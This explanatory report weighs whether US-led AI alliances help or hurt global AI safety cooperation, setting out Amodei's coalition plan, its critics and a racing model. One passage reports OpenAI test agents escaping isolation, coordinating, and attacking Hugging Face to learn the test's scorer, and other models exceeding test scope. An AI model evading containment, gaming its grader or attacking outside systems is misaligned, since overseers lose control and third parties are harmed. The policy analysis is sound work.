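# Do AI alliances of democracies help or harm global cooperation on AI safety?

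## What an AI bloc is and how it could affect safety cooperation

An AI bloc is a group of states that shares advanced AI inputs or rules among its members and withholds them from named or implied rivals. The inputs can be chips, cloud services or AI models. Most proposals have the United States and allied democracies as members and China as the main rival. The idea predates current AI models. Around the time the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum on AI principles, the Georgetown University research centre CSET was already recommending that allies pool research resources, agree on standards and apply targeted export controls to chipmaking equipment. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a fuller version. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), his proposal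 would have the United States and its allies coordinate their rules on AI risk, share critical parts of the AI supply chain and tighten controls on chip exports.

The effect of such a bloc on global AI safety cooperation depends largely on how China and other states outside it react. Supporters expect a united group with a clear lead to persuade rivals to negotiate, while critics expect it to make them less willing to cooperate.

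### Basic terms

Groups of this kind differ in how they treat outsiders. An open club offers benefits to its members and publishes entry conditions that any outside state can meet. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to this. States without nuclear weapons can join by promising not to acquire them and accepting inspections, and in return they gain a claim to help with civilian nuclear technology. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, stresses that the treaty's designers had rivals in mind as well as friends. A closed bloc bases membership on political alignment and offers outsiders no defined way in. Ryan puts Amodei's coalition in this category, calling it "a governance model built around a closed group of states". The two types differ in whether they have an accession path, which means stated conditions, steps and a decision rule for admitting outsiders,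 not just a declared hope that everyone will join one day.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025.

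Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia.

Export controls are government limits on selling or renting sensitive goods and services, such as AI chips, to foreign buyers. They can also cover AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. Because the company could not easily sort its users by nationality, it switched the models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries.

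Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Under the non-proliferation treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites and account for the material there. AI inspectors might need to see how a company trains its models, but Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that China cannot accept outside access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

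### Dangers that cross borders

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, through biological or cyber misuse, loss of human control, or war. Much of this risk would cross a bloc's borders. A pathogen designed with the help of a frontier model would spread regardless of the politics of the country where it started. An AI-run cyberattack can reach any network that uses the vulnerable software, and governments on both sides of the rivalry use much of the same software. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to servers abroad. Few developing countries appear on lists of bloc members, but Ryan adds that many are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their cyber defences are weak.

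In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident primarily to an internal prototype not intended for release, so limits on who may buy or use a finished model would not have stopped it.

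Chinese developers have had similar trouble. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published in September 2026, lists other models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi-K3. Each side could therefore learn from the other's accidents, but both have commercial and military reasons to keep their own secret.

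### The security dilemma

Arguments about blocs rely heavily on the security dilemma, a concept from the study of international politics in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Early in the Cold War, Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, explained how this can happen even when no state wants a war. With no authority above them, states have reason to fear attack or domination, so each gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure it will use that power only for protection, so they feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Their preparations then alarm the first state, which gathers more power.

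The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) lists "forming new alliances" as one way to start a security dilemma, along with building armaments and putting forces on alert.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard analysis of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Jervis uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions.

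One condition is whether others can tell defence from offence. If they can, a state can buy defensive weapons without frightening anyone, while a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its aggressive intentions. The other condition is whether defence or offence has the advantage. Jervis measures this partly by whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Timing also matters, since a state that would gain by striking first has less reason to wait. If defence costs less than the attack it offsets, arms build-ups tend to settle down, because each reply can be smaller than the move that provoked it.

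Jervis combines the conditions into four situations. He calls it "doubly dangerous" when offence has the advantage and looks the same as defence, and thinks Europe before 1914 came near this, largely because leaders believed that attack would win quickly. When offence has the advantage but is recognisable, aggression remains possible, though peaceful states get some warning. He thinks that in most periods of history defence was stronger but hard to tell from offence, which weakens the security dilemma without removing it. The world is safest when defence is both stronger and recognisable. He argues that states expecting short wars recruit allies in peacetime because they cannot wait until the fighting starts. That tends to divide the system into two camps, raises tension between them and makes cooperation harder even for states content with the status quo.

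Outsiders will often struggle to tell defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. A model that can find software flaws to repair can also find them to exploit. Anthropic itself quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who likened Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may well disagree about who is ahead.

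Analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Some expect it to favour attackers, for example by helping them invent biological weapons or locate the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Rendall and colleagues also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods. There is also disagreement about whether every gain for offence leaves states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a formal model in which states do best when defence is much stronger. As offence gains strength, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

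The theory fits AI imperfectly. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though the competition could include an arms race in military uses. This may make it harder for a bloc to reassure a rival, since a chip ban aimed at the rival's army also holds back its hospitals and factories. Rendall and colleagues add a danger that older arms races lacked. States in those races risked falling behind or going to war, but developers who cut corners on safety in an AI race could lose control of their systems, which would harm every side.

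Both sides of the debate over blocs can find support in Jervis. He argues that a state with a wide margin of safety can wait, overlook ambiguous threats and trust others more easily. But he adds that if the margin comes from being more powerful than everyone else, weaker states grow apprehensive and arm, and cooperation becomes less likely.

### Three claims against blocs

Critics claim that blocs harden rivalry, because a group that sets out to stay ahead of China gives the Chinese government a reason to speed up its own programme and to suspect offers of talks. The China-led World Internet Conference argues in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) that export controls and "technological blockades" reduce the room for cooperation and make countries less willing to take part in safety governance. ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China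 cooperation* (2026) that when Amodei called in September 2026 for the United States to slow China's progress, the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". These objections are weak evidence, because Chinese officials would object to chip limits in any case. Critics need to show that China changed what it did, and Anthropic notes that China launched its big chip-industry programmes years before the controls.

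The group's membership may matter too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the concern that a single national leader could secretly decide on a surprise move with advanced AI, and proposes a US-led partnership of allies instead of a US-only project. If partners can withdraw their support, a rival might find the group less alarming than a superpower acting alone.

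Some also claim that blocs push outsiders towards rival systems and rules. This mainly concerns non-aligned states, which belong to neither the US-led nor the China-led grouping and many of which are developing countries. A country's AI stack, meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications it relies on, is expensive to replace. A government that cannot get the American stack may take the Chinese one and later adopt standards that suit that stack. But Chinese models are also open and cheap, and American companies have adopted them even though no US-led bloc excludes those companies. Growing use of Chinese AI is therefore weak evidence for the claim unless use is growing faster in excluded countries than in similar countries with access to the American stack.

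Critics also claim that blocs prevent rivals from working together on AI risk. The United States and China have some common ground to lose, since both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) summarizes as acknowledging potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Ryan worries about verification, because inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, including countries that bloc members do not trust. But some contact may be worth losing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the hazards of safety research with a rival, including advancing AI capabilities and giving away sensitive information. The criticism is therefore serious only where blocs end work that both sides could have shared safely.

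### Three claims for blocs

Anthropic makes the clearest case that a lead over China allows time for caution. It argues that if Chinese labs are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks that tighter export controls, together with action against the copying of American models, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead helps only if it lasts and the leader uses it for safety. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that it would last, since spies could steal model weights and let a rival keep pace. The leader may also not use it for safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a US hearing at which the proposed way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. People who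 reason this way may continue to do so however long the lead is.

Defenders also claim that unity gives leverage. A rival can offer separate governments individual deals and wait for one to accept, which is harder if the governments have agreed on their terms beforehand. This is a form of negotiation from strength, the policy of building a superior position before bargaining with a rival. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states, and expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage. By CSET's count, the United States and its allies account for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development, which gives them leverage. But a weaker rival may prefer to put off any bargain until it has caught up.

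Finally, defenders claim that control of chips makes agreements enforceable. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the production of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Their governments could in principle supply a state that keeps an agreement and cut off one that breaks it. But a threat to cut supplies works only on a state that still receives them, and the United States already bars China from the most advanced chips. Leverage over China would have to come largely from offering to sell them again. The World Internet Conference argues that controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. Someone must also detect a breach before supplies can be cut off in response, so control of chips cannot replace verification.

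The historical and AI cases bear on these claims in different ways. The table sets out what would count as evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocs harden rivalry | The rival speeds up its AI programme or breaks off talks after the bloc acts, and its internal reasoning points to the bloc | The rival had the same plans beforehand, or keeps talking regardless |
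| Blocs drive outsiders to rival systems and rules | Excluded states adopt Chinese systems or rules more often than similar states with access | Excluded states buy from both sides, or states with access turn to China just as often |
| Blocs close off joint risk work | Useful exchanges stop, and the people involved trace this to the bloc's rules | Rivals share warnings or research while the bloc remains in force |
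| A lead buys time for caution | Developers that are well ahead test longer and delay risky releases | Leaders keep racing, or theft wipes out the lead first |
| Unity gives leverage | The rival concedes to a united group what it refused to divided members | The rival concedes without facing a united front, or unity makes it walk away |
| Control of chips makes agreements enforceable | A state keeps its commitments because it needs the bloc's supplies | Smuggling, home-made chips or more efficient methods let a violator carry on |

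### Where governments stood in late 2026

President Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and wanted the United States to stay ahead. His administration kept its limits on chip sales to China and led Pax Silica, a grouping that Chatham House says rests more on shared supply-chain and economic interests than on democratic solidarity. China objected to the chip limits and officially proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the World Internet Conference argued for a system centred on the United Nations. Both sides showed some interest in contact. Before the September summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the German Marshall Fund urged them to start building channels for dealing with future AI risks. According to Chatham House, many developing countries and middle powers cared more about getting access to AI than about writing strict rules for it.

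## The proposal for a coalition of democracies, and its critics

The fullest public version of the bloc strategy began as a few paragraphs in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long essay about the benefits of AI. Amodei expected AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would also favour democracy or peace. If anything, he thought, better surveillance and propaganda would help autocrats, so he wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the American research organisation RAND.

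Under this plan, a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, expands its AI systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses its lead to build "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. His carrot is an offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else and giving up the competition. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

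By June 2026 he had a programme. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million on making drones, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He gives the coalition six goals:

- Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among members, and deny them to adversaries.
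- Coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and work together against terrorists who misuse AI.
- Spread the economic benefits of AI among members, and help bring them to developing countries.
- Defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI.
- Reject AI-powered repression, and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- Cooperate on economic policy if AI causes job losses that spread across borders.

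The second goal would extend the testing rules that Amodei wants for the United States to the whole coalition. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei argues that compatible rules would cost companies less and let regulators learn from each other. Both arguments also apply to regulators outside the coalition, and neither depends on withholding chips.

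Amodei would start with like-minded democracies, then admit less aligned countries that are "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". He does not say who would write the standards or decide whether a country had met them. Ideally, he says, the entire world would join. Even if some countries stayed out, he thinks the coalition would leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

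### Anthropic's case for a long lead

A month before Amodei's second essay, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the one it wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. To lengthen it, the company wants governments to cut off Chinese labs' access to American chips and to stop distillation, in which a lab collects huge numbers of answers from a rival's model, often through fake accounts, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter chip restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two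 others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. US law did not forbid this, because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

There is good evidence that limited access to chips holds Chinese labs back. Some of it comes from Chinese executives, one of whom called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge", although executives who want to buy chips have a reason to say so. It is less certain that an advantage in compute would produce a lead of one or two years, and Anthropic says only that such a lead "may be possible". So far, a very large gap in compute has produced a gap of months between the models. Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation for the gap being this small. If the skill of Chinese engineers explains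 more of it than Anthropic thinks, stopping smuggling and distillation will gain less time.

To support its claim that a close race weakens safety, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that American labs are more careful, and so that it matters which country leads. But a comparison between countries does not show that a close race makes either country's labs less careful.

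American labs also face pressure from one another. Even in the 2028 scenario that Anthropic prefers, several labs compete at the frontier, all of them American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the only real race to human-level AI is among companies mostly based in the United States. A longer lead over China would not end that race.

The claim that talks with China would go best if democracies had a large lead in AI has the least support, because it is a forecast of how the Chinese government would respond to a lead that does not yet exist. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese AI experts in the meantime.

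Anthropic sells frontier AI and would gain from several of these policies. Curbs on distillation protect its models from cheap imitation, chip controls hold back foreign competitors, and government promotion of American AI exports could bring it customers. But the mandatory tests that Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too. Because of its commercial interest, Anthropic's own forecasts, such as how long a lead the policies would secure, warrant more caution than the court cases and test results it cites, which outsiders can check.

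### A race with no human winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the entente plan in the month it appeared. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. His argument runs as follows:

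1. If democracies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. So whoever finishes first, people on both sides are likely to lose control to machines.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

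The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Tegmark points out that forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they used to, and that controlling it has proved harder than many researchers expected. He adds that most safety training teaches models not to say harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged, and he challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives his view some support, since a leading developer failed to keep its own agents isolated during a test.

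Amodei accepts that loss of control is a serious risk, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about how large it is and what to compare it with. Someone who thinks the chance of losing control is small and the chance of permanent AI-powered dictatorship is large could reasonably prefer a race. Tegmark thinks methods for controlling AI are unlikely to be ready in time, so humans would probably lose control whether China or the United States won.

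Tegmark wants countries to set safety standards for AI, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. Developers could sell AI tools they can control, but would have to hold back AGI until they could quantify its risks. He notes that regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

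Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In his 2026 essay, he also takes aviation as a model and would let governments block an AI system over the risk of losing control of it. They still disagree about the burden of proof. Tegmark would make developers show that a system is controllable, while Amodei would let the government intervene if outside testers found an unacceptable risk. Amodei's rules would weaken Tegmark's second premise inside the coalition, because its members could not skip the same precautions. The rules would not bind China, which would be outside the coalition that writes them.

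### When the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by supporters of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They then examine what follows. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

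If both assumptions hold, a rival that sees the United States getting close to superintelligence has good reason to stop it. The rival might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It might also keep up by stealing the research, but if good American security prevented that, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons the rival might hold back, and none of them supports racing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the energy, equipment and people it would need. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is too close to leave any time for safety.

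The same assumptions make losing control more likely. For one state to gain a decisive advantage before others could respond, its AI would have to improve extremely fast. Methods of control would then have to work on systems far more powerful than the ones engineers had tested them on. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would hold decisive power over their own country as well. Katzke and Futerman think this would threaten American democracy.

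Given these dangers, they argue, the choice whether to race is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example uses these values, with the first state's result given first:

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
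| First state holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| First state races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine, so each side needs only a little trust in the other.

The answer depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which the example sets at 2. At a value of 9, holding back would make sense only if a state thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, racing would always be better and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's hope of an "eternal 1991" implies that winning alone is worth a great deal. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth little, because the winner would first have to avoid a war, then keep control of its AI, then remain a democracy.

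They also admit that a government could choose to race while knowing the risk. In one of their examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the officials consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. By the same arithmetic, an agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would change their decision.

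Anthropic describes an "ongoing contest for advantage", so it would reject the picture of a race with a finish line. It expects an overwhelming American lead to deter aggression. This partly answers the objection, since Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual progress would probably not produce a decisive advantage, and that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But Amodei says that a three-year gap could be like putting Marines against swordsmen, and Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years. A Chinese official who believed both statements would have reason to worry well before the lead was complete.

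Amodei has a better answer on the danger to democracy. He would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and other legal checks, ban their domestic use, and stop governments from buying bulk data about their own citizens. He wants coalition members to adopt similar safeguards, but they might not. The magazine Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to the conduct of the current American government, whose military would be among the first to use the coalition's AI.

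### Talk that brings on a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objects to the idea behind the strategy, that of a race to decisive advantage. He has called it a "dangerous fiction", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by one of his co-authors. His earlier paper with Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including careless development and a higher risk of conflict.

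He argues that China's government is not racing to superintelligence, though American companies and officials keep saying it is. Chinese leaders hear this too. If they come to believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, they will have a reason to start racing, and the claim will become true. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* makes the same point about lobbying in Washington, which people in China also hear.

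The evidence that China is not racing to build AGI is fairly strong. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

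Anthropic replies that China is still competing hard. The state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and the army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both accounts can be right, since a government can want AI in its factories and weapons without trying to build superintelligence. Transformer notes that relying entirely on more compute would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, export controls may be part of the reason China is not racing, which complicates the case against them.

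There is less evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is one person's account, and showing a wider effect would require records of official decisions.

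The effect on American policy is easier to see. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that the White House plan was titled "Winning the Race" and called for removing barriers to innovation. Amodei can fairly reply that he uses the rivalry with China to argue for stricter rules, and that Anthropic has supported AI safety laws in three states. But other companies accept his premise about the rivalry and use it to argue for looser rules.

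### Who can see the risks, and who writes the rules

Ryan questions whether a coalition of democracies could manage dangers beyond its borders, which concerns him more than whether democracies race. He argues that any serious system for managing risk needs both access for inspectors and acceptance from the people who must follow its rules. Most people accept rules more readily if they had a say in them, and a coalition of democracies would give much of the world no say.

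Access to labs matters most in China, which Anthropic describes as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs working at the frontier. A coalition without China could therefore test nearly all the most capable models made elsewhere, but could not see how Chinese labs train theirs. Admitting dozens of smaller countries would do little to change that, though they could still help, for example by reporting misuse or tracing chips and data centres on their territory.

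Many more countries would also have no say. Ryan complains that Amodei's plan includes developing countries only as recipients of benefits, even though they are exposed to AI-assisted attacks. He thinks this is especially damaging for democracies, because their claim to write the rules depends on letting others take part.

Amodei answers that members would keep full authority over their own affairs and that the coalition would become more representative as it grew. This is only a partial answer for latecomers, who would be choosing whether to accept standards the founders had already written, while the founders made staying out steadily less attractive.

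Ryan would begin with a United Nations process on how to verify rules for frontier AI. He wants the most exposed countries at the centre of setting standards, and a body with support beyond any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He cites the treaty that bans biological weapons. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for it, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. Ryan concludes that governments should start work on verification early. But the example also counts against him, because a supporter of the coalition could argue that one powerful country can stop a worldwide agreement, so a smaller group should build the tests first. These approaches could be combined if the small group published its methods and let outsiders help to improve them.

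### Denying chips to a state while inviting it to join

Amodei wants the coalition to keep chips from China and also hopes the whole world will eventually join. In principle, a coalition can do both. Governments often impose sanctions and say what would end them, and the harm from the sanctions makes the offer to lift them attractive. Chinese labs badly want American chips, so the coalition has something valuable to offer.

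The first difficulty is that Amodei has not said exactly what terms a country would have to meet. The condition he states most clearly, giving up AI-powered repression, would require the Chinese Communist Party to change how it governs. He goes further in his 2024 essay, where he hopes that uncensored AI will help dissidents in authoritarian countries and that democracies will provide information services that autocrats cannot block. A non-aligned country with a mixed record on civil liberties might accept such terms in return for chips, but China's leaders would probably see them as a demand to give up power.

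The invitation also conflicts with Anthropic's aim of widening the coalition's lead, because sharing chips with China would shrink it. The coalition would eventually have to decide that its lead had served its purpose, and Amodei does not say when. Until then, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that meeting one set of conditions would only bring another.

Countries that joined would also have to trust the coalition to keep supplying them. A member that relied on shared chips could lose them after a change of government in Washington. In June 2026, an American order cut off even customers in allied countries from two of Anthropic's models overnight. China would take a large risk by giving up its own chip industry in exchange for a promise of access.

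The coalition could make its offer more believable by asking China for safety measures and not for changes to its political system. It could sell a limited number of chips to any country that let outsiders test its frontier models, protected them from theft and reported serious accidents. That would open at least part of the bloc to any country that met these conditions. It would also mean accepting that some of the chips might help the Chinese police and army, which is what Amodei set out to prevent. If the coalition won't accept that risk, it could keep its chip controls and still exchange warnings and test methods with Chinese labs, without requiring China to join.

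## A model of competing developers: when a lead makes them more careful

Anthropic expects a long lead over China to leave time for safety work, while critics expect pursuing that lead to cause hostility and haste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model that includes both effects. The model's main formula shows how much extra lead a bloc would need to offset extra hostility.

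### The assumptions

In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*. The fastest team always wins, and only its AI is ever run. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

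A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward that rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. A Chinese official who expected a winning coalition to bring down the Communist Party might put *e* close to 1.

The trade-off between speed and safety is realistic: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one like it for both companies and governments.

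### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. Once the leader has chosen its safety level *s*, the rival can do one of two things:

- **Overtake.** To be faster, the rival must set its safety just below *s* − *D*. Its AI then works with about that probability, so overtaking is worth *s* − *D*.
- **Concede.** The leader wins, and its AI works with probability *s*. The rival values that result at 1 − *e*, so conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

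The rival concedes as long as *s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for known capabilities. The rival settles at *s* − *D*, which makes it exactly as fast as the leader, so the leader would lose if it added any more precautions.

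With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6. The rival would get 0.3 whether it overtook the leader or conceded, so it has no reason to cut corners further. If democracies form a bloc that raises *D* to 0.4 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.8. But if the bloc also convinces the rival that losing would be much worse, and *e* rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5.

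| | Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Bloc, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Bloc, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

A bloc makes the leader safer only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises the enmity. In this example the lead grows by a third, so the bloc helps as long as *e* stays below about 0.67.

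The formula supports one good argument for a bloc. Enmity cannot go above 1 in the model, so if it starts at 0.5 it can at most double. A bloc that tripled the lead would therefore improve safety however badly China reacted, and Anthropic hopes to extend a lead of several months to 12 to 24 months. But *D* measures how much safety the leader could add before a rival that took no precautions caught up, and nobody knows how to convert months into that measure. A longer lead also stops helping once *D* reaches *e*, because the lead is already large enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

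Critics can point out that the calculation includes only the rival's enmity, so the coalition's good intentions make no difference unless China believes them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects.

### The number of teams

With more than two teams, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second-place team, and adding teams tends to narrow that lead. To work out average risks, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With µ = 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, the paper's formulas give a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when more companies share a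 fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk rises.

An alliance between governments does not by itself reduce the number of competing labs. If the two leading labs are both American, and every team feels the same enmity, as the paper assumes, then pushing a Chinese lab further back in third place does not make the leader any safer. It could if enmity is unequal. An American competitor 0.2 behind, with enmity of only 0.2, would let the leader be completely safe, but a Chinese lab in third place, 0.5 behind with enmity of 1, would hold the leader's safety down to 0.5. So the case for a bloc is stronger if American companies mind losing to each other much less than China minds losing to any of them.

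Common rules inside the bloc could do more for safety than a wider lead over China. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs going through a period in which AI speeds up AI research. The labs finish this period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under a common limit on research. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a common limit. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from data, but they support the part of Amodei's plan that would coordinate safety rules among members.

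### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

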